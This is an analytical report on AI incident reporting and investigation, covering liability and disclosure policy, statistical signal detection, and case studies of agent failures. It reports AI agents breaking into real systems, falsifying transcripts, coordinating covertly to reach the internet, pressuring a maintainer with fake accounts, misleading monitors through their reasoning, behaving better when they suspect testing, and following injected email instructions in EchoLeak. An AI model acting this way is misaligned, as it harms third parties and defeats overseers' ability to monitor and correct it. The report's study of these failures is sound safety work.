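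These aviation schemes mainly protect individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake was on the aircraft and so has a strong reason to avoid repeating it. An AI developer is a company and may suffer little of the harm its systems cause. Protecting an engineer who reports a failure inside the company closely follows the aviation model, but protecting the company from regulators goes further and needs a separate justification.

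### The White House changes its approach

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October 2026, the US government's Super Intelligence Force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force named no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

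Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15, despite its warnings about delay. It did ask Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other problems. A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance, which lists notifying the government as a voluntary practice, although developers had heard within the previous week or so that disclosure was an obligation.

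The task force switched from threats to incentives at a White House meeting on November 12, where its officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an unnamed administration official, who said the old approach to enforcement might discourage companies from sharing information.

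Other accounts of the advice describe different beneficiaries. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises a think tank's newsletter, describes flexibility for companies that report AI-driven attacks against them in good faith. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), relying on Reuters, describes a discussion about operators in banking, energy and emergency services, not an adopted rule. In the July attack, one version would protect only Hugging Face, while another would also protect OpenAI.

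A presidential memo dated December 7 told agencies to review their policies immediately and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). It covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). According to 정 (2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*), the memo is meant to extend the protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act shields companies that share cyber threat information in specified ways, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress renews it.

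The memo so far offers little safe harbour (a legal promise to spare those who report from some or all sanctions). Agencies still have to decide what they will offer. They can withhold their own penalties, but a memo cannot stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. The promise may also last only 12 months, which gives people little reason to confess to something a later administration could punish.

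The October and November policies could work well together, since in the model reporting becomes more attractive both when failing to report is penalized and when those who report are treated leniently. But the administration has adopted neither measure fully. It demands disclosure without stating a penalty for withholding it, and it has so far only asked agencies to protect those who report.

### Who pays for candour

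"Protection" can mean several things, and some cost the public more than others.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains possible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The public seeing the report | Sanctions by the authority | New York's RAISE Act |
| Evidence rule | Use of the report in a lawsuit | A lawsuit based on other evidence | US railway law of 1910 |
| Waiver of sanctions | Fines or loss of a licence | Lawsuits by victims | ASRS |
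| Shield for sharing | Lawsuits over the act of sharing information | Lawsuits over the original failure | The 2015 cybersecurity act |

The case for protection is strongest for the most useful reports. Hoefer observes that a candid report may describe exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details help prevent the next incident, but they are also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. Without protection, a company's lawyers will probably remove them before anyone else can learn from them.

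But much of what a report costs a company may be money it owes to the people it harmed. Suppose the 9 in the earlier example is all compensation, and protection cuts it to 1. If discovery is 90% likely, the company would have reported anyway and paid its victims 9, so protection costs them 8 and produces no extra report. If discovery is only 20% likely, the company would have stayed silent, and its victims would have received 9 one time in five, or 1.8 on average. Protection then costs them 0.8 on average, and the authority gains a report it would not otherwise have had.

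Immunity is therefore more useful for hidden failures than for conspicuous ones. Near misses and control incidents that affect nobody outside the company are good candidates, since they leave no victims to compensate. Hugging Face noticed its own breach, so granting OpenAI immunity for it would have revealed very little. Immunity for serious harm could also make companies less careful, because they would know a prompt report would spare them the consequences. ASRS avoids much of this problem by excluding accidents and deliberate acts.

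Flores thinks lawmakers would struggle to persuade voters to accept immunity for AI companies after so many containment failures. Accascina calls this a good point but replies that a shared system would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now.

New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. There are good reasons for this. A detailed report could show attackers how to exploit an unfixed flaw, and companies will write more freely if rivals and journalists cannot request the text. But people harmed by an AI system may then never learn that its developer had already reported the same failure. The act gives them no right to sue but does not change other laws, so they may have a valid claim under one of those and no way to find the evidence for it.

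From 2028 the state must produce an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only "anonymized and aggregated information" and go to the governor and legislative leaders. With so few large developers, officials may have to remove most of the detail to keep a company anonymous. Accascina suggests a better default, based on ASRS, of keeping the reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone what was safe to publish. For AI, an authority would also need to tell identifiable victims what happened to them, since they cannot use a general lesson to claim compensation.

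## How many reports reveal a systematic fault

An authority may receive candid reports with complete records and still not know whether they indicate a systematic fault. Twenty reports of the same failure may be evidence of one, or they may only reflect how many people use the product.

### Why raw counts mislead

The number of reports an authority should expect depends on three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

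Suppose people give an AI agent a million tasks a month, and it does something harmful in one of every 10,000. If users report a tenth of those failures, the authority should expect 10 reports a month. That number could double for several reasons.

| Situation | Tasks per month | Failure rate | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 |
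| More use | 2 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 |
| More failures per task | 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 10% | 20 |
| More reporting | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 20 |
| Much more use, fewer failures per task | 4 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 20 |

The agent has become more dangerous per task in only one of these cases. In the last case, reports double even though the failure rate has halved.

To work out the failure rate, an authority has to divide the number of reports by both the exposure and the share of failures reported. A developer can usually estimate the exposure from its own logs, but the California and New York laws don't require it to include usage figures in an incident report. Estimating the share of failures reported requires a separate search for unreported ones.

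Press coverage can change that share quickly. In 2017 New Zealand's government switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, tracked reports of side effects. Before any coverage, the national monitoring centre received an average of six reports a month. In the months when television news featured patients who blamed the new version, the average was 79. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from less than one a month to 24.

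The switch had happened the year before, so a surge in use is unlikely to explain the increase. MacKrill and colleagues attribute it to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect start to feel it, or blame the drug for a symptom they would have had anyway. Some patients may also have learned that they could report side effects. An authority that saw only the counts might have suspected a bad batch.

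With AI, even exposure is hard to define. Anthropic found four break-ins by Claude in its records, or about one per 120 million transcripts searched and one per 2.3 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Its earlier scan of cybersecurity tests found three, or one per 47,000. All three rates are correct, but the first is about 2,500 times lower than the last, which is the most useful for deciding whether such tests are safe to run.

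Exposure figures also show how little a clean record proves. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* uses, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in *n*. By this rule, if the Tyler clinic's Therac-25 had harmed none of its first 500 patients, it could still have been injuring about one in 170.

### Finding a pattern without exposure figures

Drug regulators have the same problem, because they rarely know how many people took a medicine or what share of its side effects were reported. They therefore cannot calculate from reports alone how often a side effect occurs, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). Instead, they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of harms reported for one product with the mix reported for all others.

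In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) used Britain's database of suspected drug reactions to develop a widely used measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The PRR requires only four counts. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | a = 20 | b = 380 | a + b = 400 |
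| All other products | c = 200 | d = 19,800 | c + d = 20,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/400) / (200/20,000) = 5% / 1% = 5

The harm makes up 5% of the reports about this product but 1% of those about other products. At that 1% share, this product would have about four reports of the harm instead of 20.

Evans and colleagues set three minimum conditions for pursuing such a result: at least three reports of the harm, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would be likely to produce, and in this example it is about 59. Researchers still use these thresholds. *Cutaneous reporting patterns of drugs relevant to hepatocellular carcinoma*, published in October 2026, includes them among its checks.

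The ratio works without exposure figures because exposure cancels out. If twice as many people use the product, or its users become twice as likely to report every kind of harm, 20 reports in 400 become 40 in 800, which is still 5%. For the same reason, a product that caused all harms at ten times the normal rate would have an ordinary mix of reports and a PRR of about 1, so the method could miss it.

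Calculating a drug's PRR doesn't require knowing how the drug works, only the product's name and the type of harm in each report. An authority could therefore apply the same calculation to an AI system that nobody can inspect, but it would need a lot of reports and a consistent way of naming products and harms.

### Why a signal is not proof

A result that passes the thresholds is a signal, a pattern in reports that suggests a systematic fault and calls for a check. Europe's medicines regulator, EMA, uses the term "signals of disproportionate reporting", which is more precise because the drug may or may not be the reason for the unusual reporting.

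Evans and colleagues tested their method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. It produced 481 signals for 1996–98. Of these, 70% were known side effects, which suggests that the method can find real ones. Another 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

An AI regulator could similarly mistake the effects of underlying disease for a fault in a system. If hospitals used a diagnostic system only on their sickest patients, it would attract an unusually large share of death reports even if it worked perfectly.

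A chi-squared of 4 or more occurs by chance in about one of every 20 comparisons, and a database with hundreds of products and hundreds of harms allows tens of thousands of comparisons. The other two thresholds remove some of these false signals, but not all.

Publicity about a particular harm doesn't cancel out either. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. In the worked example, if publicity raised reports of the harm from 20 to 60 and changed nothing else, the PRR would rise from 5 to almost 14.

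The absence of a signal doesn't show that a product is safe. If another product generated 600 more reports of the same harm, that harm would make up almost 4% of the reports about all products except the first. The first product's PRR would fall to 1.3, well below the threshold, even though nothing about that product had changed.

Fusaroli and colleagues therefore want analysts to read the individual reports behind a signal and compare them with clinical trials, laboratory evidence and studies that follow a known number of patients. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* also recommends repeating the analysis in another country's database, because reporting habits differ between countries. Fusaroli and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers over-interpret their findings in more than 66% of published disproportionality analyses, for example by claiming that a drug caused the harm.

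Checking a signal may be easier for AI than for medicine in one respect. A developer can run the reported task thousands of times in a safe environment, on both the suspect model and another one, while an authority can't give a suspect drug to thousands of people just to test it. Rerunning the task only works if the developer still has the model and can recreate the conditions.

### Learning from accidents that did not happen

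Disproportionality analysis suits a regulator with thousands of reports. The narrow triggers in the American state laws on frontier AI may produce only a few reports a year. Nuclear regulators also have few accidents to study, so they try to learn more from each event.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979. Its analysts calculate the probability that a reported event would have led to reactor core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how the agency uses this conditional core damage probability to rank events. For a hidden fault, such as a backup pump that would not have started, analysts calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage.

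Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. The other generator starts, and nothing is damaged. If that generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the staff then had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage was 1 in 1,000. (A real analysis would include many more possibilities.) This event would just meet the NRC's threshold for a "significant" precursor.

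Real events that serious are rare. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors. An older NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade, and the last significant one it listed occurred in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, but the lid held, so a regulator that counted only accidents would not have recorded it.

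These calculations require a model of each plant. Engineers know which pumps, valves and generators prevent an event from causing core damage, and how that equipment is connected. They have decades of data on how often each part fails.

AI has no real equivalent, because nobody can list all the ways a large model might fail or calculate the probability that one unwanted action will lead to another. But people design the safeguards around the model, such as the sandbox, the monitor and the requirement for human approval. An authority could at least ask how many of these safeguards an agent got past and what would have stopped it next. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack was far more serious than the visa applications, even though neither injured anyone.

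Assigning a probability to a near miss would be risky, because AI safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three safeguards. If the failures are independent, its chance of getting past all three is one in a million. But an agent that can defeat one safeguard may well be able to defeat the next. If its chance rises to one in two for each remaining safeguard after the first success, it gets past all three one time in 400. Nuclear engineers also have to allow for a single cause that disables several parts, but those parts don't look for ways around safeguards, as an AI agent can. Until there is much better data on how AI safeguards fail, it would be more honest to simply rank near misses than to give them precise probabilities.

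### What reports on medical AI have shown

Medicine has the longest official record of AI failures, because the FDA's rules on reporting device problems also apply to devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 of these devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Two products accounted for 63% of the reports, a system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275). Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table doesn't support the higher figure, since the four largest product categories add up to only 82%. The reports are heavily concentrated either way, but it is less clear that AI devices differ from other devices in this respect.

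The concentration of reports in two products may just mean that their manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out. They also had no figures for how often people used each device, so the concentration doesn't show that the two products are dangerous. Conversely, a remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

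The reports also lacked basic information. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with about 43%. None gave the location of the event, which matters for AI because a system trained on patients in one place may do worse with patients elsewhere.

Even the categories were unreliable. The database contained two reports of deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but neither linked the death to the device. Another report recorded an injury after a heart scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The manufacturer later found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

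Better forms could fix much of this, but some systematic faults would never appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients when only 30 of them have it. A doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to report a malfunction, because the prediction allowed a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. The fault becomes obvious only when someone compares all 100 predictions with what happened. Finding faults like this, or errors that mainly affect one group of patients, requires data on successes as well as failures.

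Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on a device's performance and on significant changes to its training data or to the conditions in which people use it. That would go beyond incident reporting, but it would help an authority interpret the incident reports it receives.

A later study suggests that reports give some warning of trouble. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries.

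| Where problems appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European safety notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA database only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with problems in both sources were far more likely to have been recalled, but there were only 16 of them. The connection is also partly circular, because a European safety notice tells users about a correction and so may be part of the same response as the recall rather than an early warning of it.

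The bottom row is less encouraging, because 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers recalled had no problem on record in either source. Manufacturers may have found these faults through their own tests, or users may have noticed problems without reporting them. Problems with how people used the devices were among those most strongly associated with recalls, although Ren and colleagues had too few cases to be certain.

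### What public databases can and cannot count

Outside medicine, most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from databases built on news coverage. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, inspired by aviation's records of past accidents. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched its own monitor in 2023. According to Wei and Heim, it searches the web for media reports of incidents and classifies them.

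These sources can show that a type of failure exists, and they cover far more kinds of harm than any official scheme. But they can include a failure only after it becomes public. No journalist could have written about the false murder tip in Philadelphia, for example, until Anthropic disclosed it. Coverage probably also favours famous companies and dramatic stories over routine errors, such as wrongly rejected job applications.

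McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that this has not happened as hoped, largely because companies fear that plaintiffs will use the records against them. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

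The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), so counts from the two sources aren't directly comparable. Without exposure figures or a stable share of failures being reported, neither source can give a failure rate.

McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, since they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. This may be the quickest way to get official data, but it would leave out most harm from ordinary errors, such as a wrong diagnosis.

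### Grouping reports automatically

Several reports often describe the same event. In October 2024 the AI Incident Database held 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, an average of almost five each. A count of reports would mostly measure press interest, so editors have to match each new report to its incident by hand.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained software to match reports to known incidents. It converts the text of each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then ranks the known incidents by how closely they match. In a test on 475 reports, the right incident was among the top three 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard method based on matching words. When the software used only headlines, its score fell to 77%.

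This could save editors a lot of work, but the test was easier than the real task. Every report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new incident.

Finding reports of the same event is also much easier than finding different events with the same cause. Two articles about one warehouse accident will probably share a company, a place and a date. The visa applications and the murder tip have almost no words in common, but in both cases a model that Anthropic was running submitted a form on a live government website. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss causes that a report does not state, and they suggest using large language models to look for deeper connections. Sidhu and colleagues cite an early attempt to have language models propose causes from incident reports, though someone still needs to check a plausible cause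 inferred from a news article.

### When the product keeps changing

A medicine's active ingredient stays the same, so a regulator can add up reports over a long period. Developers change AI models much more often. Suppose an authority receives 12 reports of the same failure, spread evenly over six versions of a model. If it treats each version as a separate product, each has only two reports, below the minimum of three. If it combines them, it may blame the current version for a fault that the developer has already fixed. The authority should probably count reports both ways, which requires each report to name the exact version.

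New products also attract more attention, so reports about a drug often increase soon after it goes on sale and then decline. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists this pattern among the biases in such data. If developers replace an AI model every few months, it may be in use only during this early period. It would be misleading to compare its reports with those about an older model that people have stopped writing about.

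A system can also become less accurate without any change to the model. Babic and colleagues describe how the relationship between patients' characteristics and their health can shift over time or differ between places, so a tool that worked well in New York may do worse in California. An authority that looked only at version numbers would miss the decline.

Another difficulty is that one model may run inside hundreds of products, and a fault they share can be harder to detect by comparing one product with the rest. In the worked example, 5% of the reports about one product described a certain harm, compared with 1% for the rest. If half of the other 20,000 reports concerned products built on the same faulty model, and 5% of those also described the harm, the average for the other products would rise to 3%. The PRR would then fall from 5 to 1.7, which is too low to count as a signal. If the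 authority grouped the reports by model instead of by product, the PRR would be 5 again.

Reports therefore need to identify both the product and the model inside it. The European Commission's template for high-risk systems focuses on the product, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while CSET has proposed asking for documentation of the model as well. A user may not know which model a product contains, so the deployer or developer would often have to name it.

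This is harder with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and their developers can't see most of what happens afterwards. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build products on a model and the companies that use those products. The developer of an open-weight model also can't know the model's total exposure, so a failure rate may be available only for particular products.

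Every count also depends on what goes into each category. MacKrill and colleagues looked for reports of "foggy brain" and "brain zaps", but the New Zealand database had neither term, so they had to use "fuzzy head" and "electrical shock sensations" instead. Drug regulators at least have a standard dictionary of reactions. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to every incident.

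Fixed categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Changing the categories solves that problem but makes new counts hard to compare with old ones. The best remedy is probably to keep the original description of every report, so that an authority can reclassify old reports whenever it changes the scheme.

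The dates of reports can also mislead. Claude's January break-in came to light only in August. If incidents are counted by disclosure date, AI agents seem to have suddenly become more dangerous that summer. Counting by event date removes some of this distortion, but it always makes recent months look safer than they were, because nobody has found all of their failures yet.

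## Investigating one failure when the system cannot be read

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic gave an early explanation for three break-ins that Claude had committed during cybersecurity tests. Claude had described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real organisations by mistake. Six weeks later, Anthropic partly retracted this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its situation. Further tests suggested that Claude had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real.

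Someone investigating a failure like this can ask three questions:

- What did the system do?
- Under which conditions does it do so again?
- Why do its internals produce that behaviour?

Anthropic reconstructed Claude's actions in detail and reproduced many of them, but found no single root cause in the training. It could still prevent a repeat by properly isolating its tests from the internet, which it believes would have stopped these break-ins.

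Knowing what happened and what conditions make it recur is often, but not always, enough for a remedy. Once Hager showed that fast editing triggered the overdoses in Tyler, operators could avoid editing prescriptions quickly, even if nobody had yet found the error in the code. But that precaution could not protect the patient in Yakima who was overdosed nine months later because of a different error in the same software.

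### Logs and transcripts

A transcript records an agent's instructions, its actions and the results it received. If the developer has kept the transcript, it is the obvious place to start, but it may be incomplete, false or too long for anyone to read.

All three problems arose when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The false entries found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

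In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that investigators should treat anything an agent produces as untrusted, and that developers should protect the systems that record it as carefully as other critical security systems. Rein also thinks current agents are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. In one OpenAI case Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

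A second set of records makes falsification easier to detect. Hugging Face itself reconstructed around 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. An investigator can check whether the developer's transcripts match the victim's reconstruction.

The length of the transcripts was a harder problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so AI agents had to do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that took some time to notice. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Having another developer's model check a sample might have reduced that risk.

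### Running the failure again

A transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion. To find out whether it usually does that, an investigator has to rerun the exact model with the same settings in a realistic copy of its environment.

Rerunning a model can change how an incident looks. One of Anthropic's internal research models broke into several systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

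The investigator can then change one condition at a time. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes files that staff still need. The log shows that the disk was nearly full. The investigator repeats the task 200 times in a copy of the system, then makes two separate changes and runs each version 200 times.

| What the investigator changed | Runs | Runs with deleted files | Failure rate | Plausible range (95%) |
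|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 24 | 12% | 8–17% |
| Freed some disk space | 200 | 6 | 3% | 1–6% |
| Told the agent not to delete anything | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0–2% |

Freeing disk space cut the failure rate by 9 percentage points. The margin of error for that difference is:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) ≈ 0.05

The true reduction is therefore probably between 4 and 14 points. With only 20 runs of each version, the investigator would have expected two or three failures with a full disk and zero or one with free space, a gap that chance could easily produce.

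A full disk makes the failure more likely but isn't the only cause, since the agent still deleted files in six runs with plenty of space. The instruction not to delete anything worked better, with no failures in 200 runs, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, or 200 failures in 10,000 similar tasks. The company might do better to stop the agent from deleting anything without a person's approval, which it could do without learning why a full disk affects the model.

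Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In reruns of the unedited transcript, the model interacted with the company's systems 69% of the time, often only to read from them. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years only lowered the rate to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a more forceful note in the instructions cut it to zero.

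More evidence that the company was real did not help, because the model had already identified it as real. The issue was whether the model had permission. The original instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, so an obvious remedy is to list them.

Reruns also have weaknesses. Anthropic usually started them partway through a transcript, so the model may have continued bad behaviour already in the transcript. Another model simulated the responses from the outside world, and AI graders classified most of the results. Comparing the rates from two sets of reruns is more reliable than using either rate alone, because a grader's errors are likely to affect both.

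### Comparing model versions

If an older version of a model doesn't fail in the same situation, a change between the versions may be the cause. To make this comparison, the developer has to keep old versions and a record of what it changed.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty cybersecurity test and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository in one of the real incidents, took such an action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

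The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they described their surroundings as simulated, which they were. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic had partly fixed the problem. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside a test.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after an incident in its own tests. AISI (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its first report, which Willison quotes, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer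 models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being evaluated.

Developers usually change many things between versions, so comparing versions rarely isolates one cause. Training a special version can help. Anthropic had already trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead to such an attack. It doesn't prove that this happened at OpenAI, whose models and training were different.

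### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal things that their actions alone don't. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite writing in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. An investigator needs the raw text to use this evidence, but developers often keep it private.

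The written reasoning may also be misleading, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. While the model pursued its task during the incident, its reasoning clearly treated the results of its actions as signs of the real internet only 1% of the time. Yet when Anthropic showed the same results one by one to separate copies of the model, the copies classified 79% as probably coming from real systems.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. An investigator who asked in only one way would have got a misleading answer.

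A model's reasoning can mislead automatic monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. Training can make the problem worse. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

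Interpretability research instead examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders usually need the developer's help. One of Anthropic's tools translates activations into short descriptions. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated. For 44 of those actions, the tool found signs that the model represented its surroundings as real.

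This might mean the model's reasoning did not match its internal state, but the tool can also invent things. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. This method comes closest to explaining why a model did something, but for now it is among the hardest to rely on. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

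### Sorting the causes

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for organising this evidence. It borrows from investigations of human error, which look for a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last person to make a mistake. The framework divides the causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups.

| Cause | What it includes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods; the developer's standing instructions; the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools | Those instructions; documentation; records of changes; logs from the connecting software |
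| Context | The task; the tools available; the information the agent received | The user's request; web pages and files the agent read; each tool's permissions, condition and errors |
| Cognitive error | A failure to notice, understand, decide or act properly | Written reasoning; outputs and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" in their framework to mean observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. Written reasoning and records of actions are the most widely useful evidence because they help to identify system and context causes as well as cognitive errors.

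They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential information, without the user doing anything. The context cause was the malicious email in an inbox the assistant could read. The system cause was that Microsoft's software did not filter out the instructions or the harmful output.

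The cognitive error is less clear. The assistant may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public information doesn't show how well the fix addresses either possibility. Ezell and colleagues would want the logs, the model's reasoning and records of the defences before and after the fix.

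Even the developer may not know why a system failed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together caused this. An investigator who tested only one change at a time could miss such a cause, so investigators sometimes need to test changes in combination.

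### What the Hugging Face investigations found

OpenAI and the METR team published reports on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's covers the technical history and what the company plans to change, while METR's focuses on how the agents behaved.

OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May 8, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. It failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent used the server to leave a note asking for a missing file, and others soon began replying and adding their own requests. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, partly by using information they had shared.

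An internal OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to a cybersecurity test that was using the server as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

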